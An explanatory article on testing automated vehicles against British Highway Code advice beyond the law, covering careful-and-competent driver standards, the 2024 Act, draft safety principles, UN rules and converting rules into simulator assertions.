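# Testing automated vehicles against safety norms that go beyond the law

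## What drivers must do and what they are advised to do

An automated vehicle does all of its own driving, within stated limits, without a human watching the road. Regulators and developers test such vehicles for compliance with traffic law, but the law covers only part of good driving. Much of what careful drivers do, such as leaving room for a cyclist or dropping back in the rain, comes from advice and training, and a vehicle can disregard much of that advice without breaking any specific prohibition. Testing against safety norms beyond the law means measuring whether the vehicle also follows the advice, and deciding how much it matters when it does not. Great Britain is useful for studying this because a single official document, the Highway Code, contains both legal requirements and advice, and words them differently.

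Suppose an automated vehicle makes a short trip on a wet afternoon. It drives down a town street at 28 mph, under a 30 mph limit, and overtakes a cyclist with 0.9 metres to spare. It then drives past a woman waiting on the kerb at a zebra crossing (a striped crossing without traffic lights). Finally, it joins a dual carriageway and settles at 60 mph, 27 metres behind a van, a gap of one second. Nobody gets hurt or has to brake hard.

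Rule 163 of the Highway Code (*Using the road (159 to 203)*) advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, to leave more in bad weather, and to wait behind the cyclist where there is no room. Under Rule 195, drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. Rule 126 (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*) advises a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads and at least double that in the wet, so the vehicle kept a quarter of the advised distance from the van. The gap is longer in the wet because stopping distances are at least twice those on dry roads, according to Rule 227 (*Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*).

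The vehicle went against all of this advice but broke none of the outright bans. Rule 165 lists places where a driver must not overtake, including across a solid white line on the driver's own side and after a "No Overtaking" sign, but it does not list passing a cyclist too closely.

### How the Code separates law from advice

The Highway Code's *Introduction* explains how the wording of a rule separates law from advice. A rule with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" is a legal requirement, and breaking it is a criminal offence. Such rules include a short reference to the legislation behind them. Rules with "should", "should not", "do" or "do not" are advisory. Under Rule H2, drivers "MUST give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing" and "should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a zebra crossing". Only the advice applied to the woman on the kerb, but the legal requirement would have applied if she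 had stepped onto the crossing.

Capital letters do not always mark a legal requirement. Rule 166 opens with "DO NOT overtake if there is any doubt", which is advice. Mandatory rules are not always more precise than advisory ones, either. Rule 163 is advisory but gives a distance in metres, while Rule 144 is mandatory and forbids driving "without due care and attention", which cannot be measured in the same way. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) calls Rule 144 a perfect illustration of how the rules treat driving as a uniquely human practice. This is awkward for testers because some of the easiest rules to check have no direct legal force, while the broadest legal duty is among the hardest to check.

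The advice can also change while the law stays the same. According to the Highway Code's *Updates*, the revision of 29 January 2022 added guidance on overtaking distances and on giving way to people waiting to cross at junctions. Cycling UK, a charity that campaigned for several of the changes, says in *Changes to the Highway Code* that none of those it covers created a new "must". From that day, a vehicle that habitually passed cyclists at 0.9 metres would therefore have fallen short of the published distance without committing a new offence. Any test report has to state which edition of the Code the assessor used.

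Still, the Code has more official standing than ordinary safety advice. Under section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a minister who wants to make substantive changes to it must consult representative organisations and lay the changes before Parliament for forty days, and either House can block them.

### Advice as evidence

Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person's failure to follow the Code "shall not of itself render that person liable to criminal proceedings", but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on it as tending to establish or negate liability. A cyclist suing a driver can cite the driver's failure to leave 1.5 metres, and the driver's insurer can cite any failure by the cyclist to follow the Code.

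"Tending to" is weaker than it may sound, because a party can rely on a breach of the Code and still lose on the facts. *Personal injuries Motorcycle accidents* (2024), a legal guide to motorcycle claims, states that someone who breaches the Code has not necessarily been negligent, and that someone who observes it may still have been. In *Lac and others v Clayton*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2009, a car came over the brow of a flyover and hit three men who had gone back to their own car. According to the judgment published by the National Archives, the defence cited section 38(7) and two paragraphs of the Code to argue that the men shared the blame because they should have moved somewhere safer. The trial judge thought that the Code applied only by analogy and that it was not obvious how anyone could follow it on a flyover. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal.

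The advice is relevant to criminal law in a second way, because Parliament defined careless driving by comparison with a person instead of listing forbidden acts. Under section 3ZA of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a driver lacks due care and attention if, and only if, the driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". (Police drivers with prescribed training have a separate version of the test.) For the more serious offence of dangerous driving, section 2A requires that the driving fall *far* below the same standard and that the danger be obvious to a competent and careful driver.

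To decide whether driving was careless, a court has to work out what a competent and careful driver would have done. The definition of careless driving does not mention the Highway Code, but the Code is official advice to drivers, so it is a natural place to look. Leaving a one-second gap behind the van breaches Rule 126. That breach is not itself an offence, but it helps to show that the driving fell below the required standard, which is the offence of careless driving.

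The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists momentary or inadvertent driving too close to the vehicle in front as an example of what may be careless, and driving "much too close" as an example of what may be dangerous. *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, can therefore tell motorists that tailgating is against the law even though the two-second gap is only a "should".

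The claim that the vehicle on the wet afternoon drove legally is therefore only loosely true. A human who drove the same way could be charged with careless driving, and the gap behind the van seems the hardest part to defend.

Overly cautious driving can also fall short of the legal standard. Section 3ZA treats driving as inconsiderate only if it inconveniences other people, and the CPS examples include unnecessarily slow driving and braking without good cause. A driving system that drives very slowly and stops for shadows may therefore drive badly even if it never hits anyone.

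All of this law was developed with human defendants in mind, but it is relevant to automated vehicles because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and the draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, use the careful and competent human driver as their standard.

Other countries divide law from advice differently. In the United States, a yellow plaque under a bend warning shows an advisory speed. Drivers can exceed it without breaking the posted limit, but state laws generally also require a speed that is reasonable for the conditions, and the plaque can help to show that a driver's speed was unreasonable. German traffic regulations begin by requiring everyone not to harm or endanger others, or to obstruct or inconvenience them more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Since 2020 they have also required motor vehicles to leave at least 1.5 metres when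 overtaking cyclists in built-up areas and 2 metres outside them. Passing a cyclist at 0.9 metres, which goes against advice in Bristol, therefore breaks a specific rule in Berlin.

### The vocabulary of testing

Before judging a drive like the one above, an assessor needs to know whether the vehicle was supposed to be driving itself. Its *operating limits*, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The Highway Code mentions road type, time of day, weather, location and speed as things that may restrict a self-driving vehicle. If the manufacturer had excluded heavy rain, the first fault on the wet afternoon would be that the system was driving in it, and the second would be the gap to the van.

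A *scenario* describes a traffic situation, and testers write it at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses only words, such as "a vehicle overtakes a cyclist on a wet two-way street". A logical scenario gives ranges of values, such as a cyclist riding at 10 to 25 km/h in a lane 2.8 to 3.6 metres wide, with an oncoming car 50 to 200 metres away. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so the cyclist rides at 18 km/h in a lane 3.0 metres wide, with the oncoming car 120 metres away. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario can produce thousands of them.

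Most of those runs take place in a *driving simulator*, a program that models the road, the other road users and the vehicle's movement, and gives the driving software a simulated version of what it would encounter on the road. The simulator records where everything was at each moment. Assessors can then apply assertions, which are pass-or-fail checks on the recorded data. They can also put a simulated cyclist in a dangerous position as often as they like without putting anyone at risk.

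A *black-box test* uses only the system's observed behaviour, not its internal plans. This fits the legal definition fairly well, since section 3ZA is about the way a person drives, but not perfectly, because subsection (3) says a court must also consider circumstances that the driver is shown to have known about. An outside observer can measure the 0.9 metres, but cannot tell whether the system detected the cyclist and judged the gap acceptable, or never detected them.

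*Time to collision* is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. For one vehicle following another in the same lane, it is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds:

time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of follower − speed of leader)

Suppose the van has slowed to 40 mph and the automated vehicle is 20 metres behind it, still doing 60 mph. The gap is closing at about 9 metres per second, so the time to collision is a little over two seconds and the automated vehicle needs to brake.

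Time to collision is a standard measure of danger in traffic research, but on its own it would miss both distance faults on the wet afternoon. While the van and the vehicle behind it both travel at 60 mph, the difference in speed is zero, so the formula gives no finite time. If the van brakes and both can brake equally hard, the vehicle has to start braking within one second of the van, because its gap is one second long. The time gap, which is distance divided by the follower's own speed, reflects this risk. Time to collision also misses the cyclist, because a vehicle alongside at 0.9 metres is on a parallel path and would never meet the cyclist if both held their course. The measure shows a danger only if the cyclist swerves, for instance round a pothole, and by then there may be no time left to avoid a collision.

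### Why counting collisions misses most of this

Counting crashes is the simplest way to score a driving system, but it misses most ignored advice because ignoring advice rarely causes a crash. Suppose that one in 100,000 close passes of a cyclist leads to contact (an invented rate). A vehicle that makes 10,000 close passes would then cause 0.1 collisions on average, and the chance that it causes none would be about e^(−0.1), or 90%. An assessor who counts collisions would therefore most likely record none, even though measuring passing distances would show all 10,000 close passes.

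Figures for following distance suggest a comparable imbalance on real roads. GB News' *Drivers warned of little-known Highway Code rule 'enforced by police'* reports Department for Transport data showing that a quarter of drivers in free-flowing traffic left less than two seconds, and National Highways data showing that tailgating killed or seriously injured 147 people on England's motorways and major A-roads. The two figures come from different bodies and measure different things, so they can't be combined into a rate. But short gaps are plainly routine, and serious injuries from them are rare by comparison.

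A collision count also does not measure the quality of the driving, which is the legal test for careless driving. Under CPS guidance, injury or death does not by itself turn a collision into careless driving, so a vehicle can be blameless even in a fatal crash. Driving can also be careless when the road is empty. On crash counts alone, a vehicle that another driver hits from behind at a red light scores worse than one that spends the day following other vehicles at a one-second gap without crashing.

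Some of the harm happens without a crash. Rule 125 of the Highway Code describes inappropriate speed as intimidating and as a deterrent to walking, cycling and riding horses. Ricci and colleagues write that near misses can also put people off cycling. Police also act before anyone gets hurt. *Road safety laws*, from the government's THINK! road safety campaign, describes Operation Close Pass, in which selected forces teach drivers how much room to leave when they overtake cyclists.

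Ricci and colleagues also ran focus groups and online discussions with members of the public in and around Bristol. Participants wanted to know how the vehicle would handle ordinary situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, responding to a pedestrian who was about to cross, and edging out into heavy traffic. Ricci and colleagues contrast these concerns with those of software developers, who mostly discuss rare and extreme situations and tend to assume that ordinary ones need no special attention.

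## Choosing the standard to test against

An assessor who has measured a passing distance of 0.9 metres still has to decide how much it counts against the vehicle. Rule 163 gives a figure for passing distance, but most aspects of driving have no official figure, and even careful drivers sometimes fall short of the advice. The assessor therefore needs an overall standard, which in practice means choosing a human driver to compare the vehicle with.

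### Average, blameless or careful

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three candidate safety standards and published the results in a joint report, *Automated vehicles*, in January 2022. From most to least demanding, the standards required a vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. No standard won a majority of the 89 responses. The average driver standard received 24, the competent and careful driver standard 22, and the no-fault-accident standard 5. The other 38 proposed variations or something else.

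Much of the case for using the average driver as the standard came from industry. Five AI, a British developer, argued that too high a standard at the outset would be impossible to meet, or to prove that one had met, and would deny the public the benefits in the meantime. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders warned of needless casualties during the delay. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, estimated that the average human has an accident once in every 50,000 hours of driving. The company called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It used American statistics, which matters because, as the Law Commissions pointed out, some American states have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths.

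The average driver is a problematic standard because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified. The Law Commissions noted that society prosecutes such drivers and often imprisons them, whereas under this standard regulators would have to accept that an automated vehicle could occasionally crash the way a drunk driver does. An average can also hide who gets hurt. Transport for London reported that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the capital in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. A vehicle that made cycling somewhat more dangerous could still beat the average if it protected its own passengers very well.

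The few supporters of the no-fault driver liked it because it seemed easier to measure. ITS United Kingdom, a transport technology body, thought a standard based on fault was more practical because courts would have to work out in detail what a competent and careful driver would achieve. CertiCAV, another respondent, wanted to replace the legal idea of fault with a technical definition that a machine could check.

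Insurers and safety groups tended to prefer the standard of a competent and careful driver, arguing that the public would expect more of a machine than a slight improvement on the average driver. Cycling UK suggested a stricter version, in which the vehicle must never do anything that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Others wanted a standard higher than any human driver could meet. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its network by 2041, asked for vehicles that are safer than a competent and careful driver and keep improving. The research project Driverless Futures? cited early evidence that many people want self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional ones.

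These options differ in what they cover as well as in how strict they are. The average-driver and no-fault standards are about accidents, so the vehicle on the wet afternoon would pass both. The competent and careful driver standard is about conduct, so it gives the assessor a reason to object to the overtaking itself. It also suits testing before launch. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering and testing company, told the Law Commissions that nobody has ever been able to compare a new form of transport's accident rate with its predecessor's before the new one was in wide commercial use. It said a safety standard can only be "a guiding philosophy" until then.

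The Law Commissions regarded the acceptable level of risk as a political question and did not choose a standard themselves. They recommended that the transport secretary publish a measurable one that included a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

### "Safely" and "legally" in the 2024 Act

Parliament then ruled out the lower options in section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary can therefore set a standard above the careful and competent driver, but not one based on the average driver.

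Section 1 of the Act sets the test a vehicle must pass before ministers can authorise it. The manufacturer must intend the vehicle to travel without anyone controlling it or watching the road, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it travels "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Ministers must have particular regard to the safety principles when judging whether it can travel safely. The Act provides no equivalent document for judging whether it can travel legally, and it does not define "acceptably" in either case. The result can vary by place and circumstances, so the same vehicle might pass on a motorway and fail in a town centre.

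Under section 44, a traffic infraction is anything the vehicle does while driving itself that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The Highway Code's mandatory rules fall under "legally", but its advice can fall under both "legally" and "safely", because careless driving is an offence. Leaving a one-second gap in the rain goes against advice, but if a court would convict a human of careless driving for it, the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. It would be hard to show that a system that habitually leaves such gaps has an acceptably low risk of committing infractions. An assessor who checked legality only against specific prohibitions, such as speed limits and solid white lines, would miss these infractions.

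Under section 44, regulators must also assume that nobody can prove anything about the mental state of the imaginary person in control. This suits black-box testing. A human's trial for careless driving can depend on what the driver knew, but for an imaginary driver the assessment appears to depend only on what the vehicle did and what a careful driver would have noticed, both of which an outside observer can study.

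The difference between law and advice is clearer after authorisation. Under section 8, a single traffic infraction gives the minister a ground for suspending, changing or withdrawing the authorisation. Ignoring advice is not a ground in itself, but it matters if it amounts to careless driving, breaches a requirement of the authorisation, or shows that the vehicle no longer passes the section 1 test.

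### The draft safety principles

The Department for Transport published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles*. The draft sets the standard at a level of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent human drivers, the lowest that section 2 permits.

The department's main argument against a higher standard is that nobody has defined one. When it asked in 2025 what a better-than-careful driver would do, many answers described what a careful driver already does. It also wanted to match the UN rules described below, because extra British demands could slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. Some respondents thought the lower standard unambitious for machines that do not get tired or drunk, and a report by DG Cities found that a higher one could significantly increase public support. But one respondent worried that vehicles that seemed too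 cautious might provoke aggressive driving from the humans around them.

The department's point about definition has some merit for testing, since an assessor cannot apply a standard that nobody has described. But that is a reason to describe it, as the department also had to do for careful and competent driving. There, it listed behaviours and decided against a numerical target such as a percentage cut in collisions. Assessors can observe behaviours before launch, in simulation, on a track or in road trials. People also seem to think about driving in terms of behaviour. Most respondents, and most participants in workshops that the department commissioned, explained careful driving by what drivers do.

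The behaviours fell into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users, and road conditions. The department added matters specific to automated vehicles and arrived at ten principles. In summary, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times, including when something unexpected happens;
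3. predict and detect hazards, and act in good time;
4. adapt to the road and the weather, and keep safe margins;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
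9. drive itself only within its operating limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates, with any comparison to human drivers using representative British data.

An assessor could look for most of these in a single drive, but not Principle 6, because no individual journey can show that road safety in Great Britain has improved for all. The yearly monitoring that section 38 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires is better suited to showing this.

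The approach depends on the department's belief that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles together will be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will be safer overall. This is plausible, but good driving in ordinary traffic is a sign that a human has wider abilities, such as recognising a fallen ladder as an obstacle, and software that drives equally well may lack them. It could keep perfect distances for a month and then fail in a way that no careful person would. The consultation accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks, especially in mixed traffic.

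### What principle 1 leaves open

For anyone testing against advisory rules, principle 1 is the most important of the ten and the least clear. Its heading refers to the whole Highway Code, but the explanation beneath it covers traffic laws, speed limits, signs, road markings, and temporary restrictions such as diversions. It includes nothing like the 1.5-metre passing distance in Rule 163 or the two-second gap in Rule 126, and the draft does not distinguish "must" rules from "should" rules.

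A developer could read this narrowly, arguing that the heading mentions the Code because it is a convenient guide to the law, and that the explanation shows what the department meant. A cycling group could answer that the explanation begins with "This includes", so the list only gives examples, and that the words "and the Highway Code" would add almost nothing if they meant only the law. On a reading between these two, the minister would weigh departures from the Code's advice without treating each one as a failure. This seems the most natural reading, because courts already use the Code that way for human drivers. However, an assessor would still not know how often a vehicle may depart from a "should" rule, or which of these rules matter most. Some clearly cannot apply, such as the advice to take a break of at least fifteen minutes after every two hours of driving.

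On the narrow reading, other principles would still cover the wet afternoon. The gap behind the van was hardly a safe margin for the weather (principle 4), and the treatment of the cyclist and the woman at the crossing was not considerate (principle 7). But neither principle contains a figure. One developer could call 0.9 metres considerate, another could insist on 1.5, and both could claim to comply. Only principle 1 names the Code, which supplies distances and times. If principle 1 covers only the law, an assessor loses the best official source of thresholds for anything beyond the law.

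Principle 10 has a similar omission. Where a developer compares its vehicle with humans, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted, and "follow traffic rules", but the principle does not specify whether those rules include the two-second gap. If they do, the comparison group must exclude the quarter of drivers who, on the department's figures, follow more closely than that in free-flowing traffic. If they do not, the vehicle can follow closely too and still match its human benchmark.

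Responses to the consultation differed. The technology trade association techUK supports both the standard and the use of behaviours, according to its response summary, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. It also asks for the principles to "be applied flexibly, judging classes of behaviour proportionately and in context". This request would fit the middle reading of principle 1, and would also suit techUK's members.

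The law firm Stewarts wanted firmer wording. According to Clinch and Chamberlayne's article on its response, the firm objected that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard the principles are supposed to express. The criticism is fair, because inconsiderate driving in British law means driving that inconveniences people, and a close pass can do much worse. The firm also wanted principle 6 to require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than "seek to" minimise it as in the draft, but conceded that this might be too ambitious for the first vehicles. Finally, it wanted the principles to cover riders of micromobility vehicles (including e-scooters), a class the Highway Code does not yet recognise.

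The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October, techUK reported that the department would analyse the responses next, and that a consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework was due around the turn of the year. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until then. Later revisions are easier to make, because they take effect after forty days unless either House objects. If the first version leaves principle 1 as it is, the department could clarify it in a revision.

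### What drivers do and what they ought to do

Principle 1 can also conflict with principle 5. If the vehicle slows for the woman waiting at the zebra crossing, as Rule 195 advises, a driver behind who is used to cars carrying on may find this unpredictable.

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of good driving, which it calls Drivership, on this difference between what people predict and what they think is right. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which promotes the idea as its own, so this is a developer's view of how others should judge its product.

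The paper takes two terms from social philosophy. An *empirical expectation* is a belief that other people will behave in a certain way, usually because they have done so before. A *normative expectation* is a belief that they ought to. The two can differ widely, as they do for drink-driving. In 2022, 30% of the drivers who died on American roads had a blood alcohol level above 0.08%, so we can reasonably predict that some drivers will be drunk, but society still believes they ought to be sober. The two nearly coincide for infant car seats, which a 2021 study found were used for 98.8% of American babies under one.

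Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add a third kind, the *furtherance expectation*, for behaviour that could improve the road system but is not yet an obligation. After a minor collision on a freeway, for example, a driver may expect from experience that the other driver will leave, although both ought to pull onto the hard shoulder. The furtherance expectation would be that both take the next exit and stop there, which might be safer still because it would lower the risk of another vehicle hitting them.

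Drivership defines good driving by what a society broadly agrees drivers should do, within the limits of what is physically and technically possible. The gap behind the van would therefore be judged against the gap that people think drivers ought to leave, regardless of how many people tailgate. The paper lists road rules and training materials for new drivers among the sources for these expectations, and the Highway Code is both. The paper also quotes earlier work that divides the rules of driving into four layers, with physics at the bottom, then legal rules, then advisory guidance, then social habit. Britain's "should" rules belong to the third layer, and Drivership gives an assessor a reason to take them more seriously than the habits in the fourth.

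It does not make the assessor's job easy, though. There is no settled view of what people ought to do on some questions, and the paper gives hands-free phone calls as an example. Some norms are also harmful. If insurers charge more to drivers who brake hard, people may come to see hard braking as bad driving, even though it is a common way to avoid a crash. The paper also accepts that driving can be safe but discourteous and still qualify as Drivership. A developer could use that to excuse driving past the woman on the kerb, by arguing that she was in no danger while she stood there.

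The limit to what is technically possible also needs scrutiny. The paper uses braking as an example. Passenger cars take 132 feet on average to stop from 60 mph, so nobody can reasonably demand that they stop in 75. Anyone can measure a stopping distance, but an outsider would find it much harder to check a developer's statement that its software cannot yet tell whether a pedestrian intends to cross. Relaxing the standard because of such statements gives the developer some control over what it must achieve to pass.

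### Is "careful and competent" too vague?

The most common complaint about the "careful and competent driver" benchmark is that nobody can say exactly who qualifies. The Department for Transport asked members of the public about the phrase in six workshops at three locations. According to the consultation, participants moderately supported it as a benchmark, and support grew when they understood that it meant better than average. But they often found the phrase ambiguous and thought it needed further explanation.

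The government replies that the same participants had no difficulty describing careful driving as a set of behaviours, and that this is why the draft statement consists of behaviours. This answers only part of the complaint, because people can agree that a careful driver leaves plenty of room for a cyclist without agreeing how much, and the ten principles are mostly as general as the phrase they explain. techUK supports the approach but still regards further guidance as vital for clarity. British courts have long managed with similar wording for human drivers, but a court considers one piece of driving after the event, with witnesses and argument. An assessor may have to judge thousands of simulated drives, and a developer needs to know what the standard requires before it builds the system.

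The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads. According to the consultation, RDW defines a careful and competent driver for this purpose as someone skilled enough to be admitted to the examiner training programme at the CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. That is a more demanding standard than an ordinary licence holder, and an assessor could in principle recruit such people to drive the same route for comparison. One participant in the British workshops similarly proposed using the advanced driving exam, which others in the room liked. British authorities are adapting their own examiners' framework for automated vehicles. However, the Dutch proposal is for motorways, where there are no zebra crossings and hardly any cyclists, so it does not yet show how well the definition would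 work in a town.

Engineers have also tried to define the careful driver mathematically. An existing UN regulation on lane keeping systems includes two computer models of how such a driver responds to the threat of a collision. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a study by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman that compared both models with recordings of real American drivers. One model, from the Japanese car industry, generally reacted later than the humans, while the other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, reacted earlier. Both models are precise, but they differ on when the same careful driver would react. Waymo has its own model, based on an unimpaired human who is watching the conflict. All three models deal with emergencies, so they are little help in judging how much room a driver should leave a cyclist in ordinary driving.

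The new UN regulation on automated driving systems leaves the choice of standard largely to manufacturers. It requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". On 31 May 2026, Britain proposed an explanation of this concept for the accompanying guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviours. A related amendment, summarised in the same document, adds that no single approach is presumed to be better and that manufacturers may combine several.

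This fits the rest of the regulation. Japan's representative explained at a March meeting, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the drafters relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road. Two manufacturers could therefore both meet the UN standard while interpreting it differently, so sharing the UN's wording, as the British draft does, brings only limited uniformity. China's representative said at a January meeting that her country was writing its own additional, more detailed provisions.

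The regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026, along with an identical set of rules under a separate agreement, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* lists the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain among the supporters. But under a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted under that treaty, and enters into force, only if no more than one-fifth of them do.

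The United States supported the UN rules but is also pursuing more exact standards at home. *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, Bloomberg, July 2026) describes the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's plan to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and set tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The plan follows a series of incidents in which robotaxis mishandled situations that human drivers commonly face.

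Certainty of that kind would remove most of the vagueness, but the agency may end up requiring the behaviours that are easiest to measure. A two-second gap can go into an objective test almost as it stands, whereas being considerate to a hesitant pedestrian cannot. The agency has not yet published a list of behaviours. Morrison aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, after a round of public comment. Separately, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on behavioural competencies. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments on which topics to cover.

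## Turning written advice into checks a computer can run

A simulator can record thousands of drives faster than anyone could watch them, so a computer has to do most of the judging. A computer cannot apply advice such as "allow plenty of room" until someone has turned it into a pass-or-fail assertion. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for deriving assertions from the Highway Code.

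### From a clause to an assertion

The assessor starts by taking a single clause, because one rule often contains several instructions. Rule 163, on overtaking, had nine bullet points in the edition that Harper and colleagues used, and they estimate that a rule can easily need five to ten assertions. (That edition predates the 1.5-metre figure, and advised giving cyclists at least as much room as a car.)

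The assessor next turns the clause into a question about what the vehicle did, then writes that question as logic. Because the Code addresses the driver as "you", the assessor writes the logic from the viewpoint of someone outside the vehicle. Harper and colleagues recommend keeping the Code's own terms as far as possible, because the last step is for a person to compare the logic with the English. They had no automatic way to confirm that the two mean the same thing.

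They apply this to the first clause of Rule 163, under which a driver should "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake". Their question is whether, as the automated vehicle begins to cross the centre line, the distance between the two vehicles is less than some set amount. The recording represents each vehicle as a rectangle on a map. The computer finds the moments when the automated vehicle's rectangle overlaps the centre line, measures the distance to the other rectangle, and passes the vehicle if

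distance to the vehicle ahead > thinking distance + braking distance

Even in this short example, a reviewer can find a source of confusion. A "yes" to the question means that the vehicle was too close, while the assertion is true when it was far enough away. An assessor who confused them would pass the bad overtakes and fail the good ones.

The assertion also applies for too long. The question is about the start of the manoeuvre, but the assertion covers every moment when the vehicle overlaps the centre line, including when it moves back in. By then it may be 15 metres in front of the vehicle it has passed, which can be reasonable at town speeds but is less than the stopping distance. Taken literally, the assertion would fail many good overtakes just as they finished.

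### Numbers that the advice leaves out

Rule 163 gives no figure for "too close", so the assessor must choose one. Harper and colleagues chose the stopping distance because a vehicle that far back could still brake safely if something went wrong as it pulled out. At 28 mph, the speed of the vehicle on the wet afternoon, their formula gives about 20 metres. The two-second gap that Rule 126 advises for faster roads would be 25 metres. In the wet, both figures should at least double. An assessor could therefore use the Code alone to justify any distance from 20 to 50 metres.

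Suppose the vehicle holds 28 mph and the cyclist ahead rides at 18 km/h, so the vehicle gains 7.5 metres every second. If it pulls out 20 metres behind the cyclist, it draws level after 2.7 seconds. If it pulls out 40 metres behind, it takes 5.3 seconds and covers an extra 33 metres on the wrong side of the road. A threshold that is too high will fail some careful drivers. Developers will also tune their software to pass, which may produce a vehicle that spends longer facing oncoming traffic or rarely overtakes at all.

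A threshold that is too low lets bad driving pass. With a threshold of five metres, a vehicle could come within 0.4 seconds of the cyclist's back wheel before swinging out and still pass that clause of Rule 163. It helps to run the check at several thresholds and publish all the results. If a vehicle passes at 20 metres but fails at 25, its result depends on the assessor's choice of threshold, whereas a vehicle that fails at 10 metres has a problem on any sensible reading of the rule.

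*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the Code into checks and uses them to train a driving model, which required similar choices. For Rule 126, it multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors, which cover traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. The paper describes its equations as a numerical interpretation of the Code, and this one is debatable. If rain doubled the distance and fog multiplied it by 1.5 (invented factors), the formula would still only double the distance in rain and fog together, but a driver who could not see far on a slippery road might reasonably leave more.

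### Checking at the right moment

Harper and colleagues sort assertions into four types by when the computer applies them. An *invariant* must hold at every step of the recording. The other three types depend on a reference point, such as the moment when a vehicle crosses a line. An *execution condition* must hold at that point, a *pre-condition* before it and a *post-condition* after it. Harper and colleagues illustrate pre-conditions and post-conditions with signalling at a motorway exit.

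| Type | Check on a vehicle leaving a motorway | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The vehicle never moves backwards | Reversing to a missed exit |
| Execution condition | The indicator is on as the vehicle crosses into the exit lane | No signal when leaving |
| Pre-condition (time) | The indicator has been on without a break for the previous five seconds | A late or intermittent signal |
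| Pre-condition (place) | The indicator was on at the last sign before the exit | No signal on the approach |
| Post-condition (time) | After starting to signal, the vehicle enters the exit lane within a set time | Signalling too early |
| Post-condition (place) | A vehicle that signals on the approach does leave | A misleading signal |

A vehicle can fail one of these checks without driving badly. If a lorry blocks the exit lane and the vehicle sensibly cancels its signal and carries on, it fails the last check in the table.

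Each check also has to specify when it applies. Harper and colleagues compare their assertions to a pattern used in testing computer chips, in which a result is expected if a trigger occurs under certain conditions. For the exit, the condition is being on a motorway, the trigger is crossing into the exit lane, and the expected result is the signal. Without conditions and triggers, checks produce nuisance failures. A check for smooth braking, for example, fails whenever the vehicle has to accelerate.

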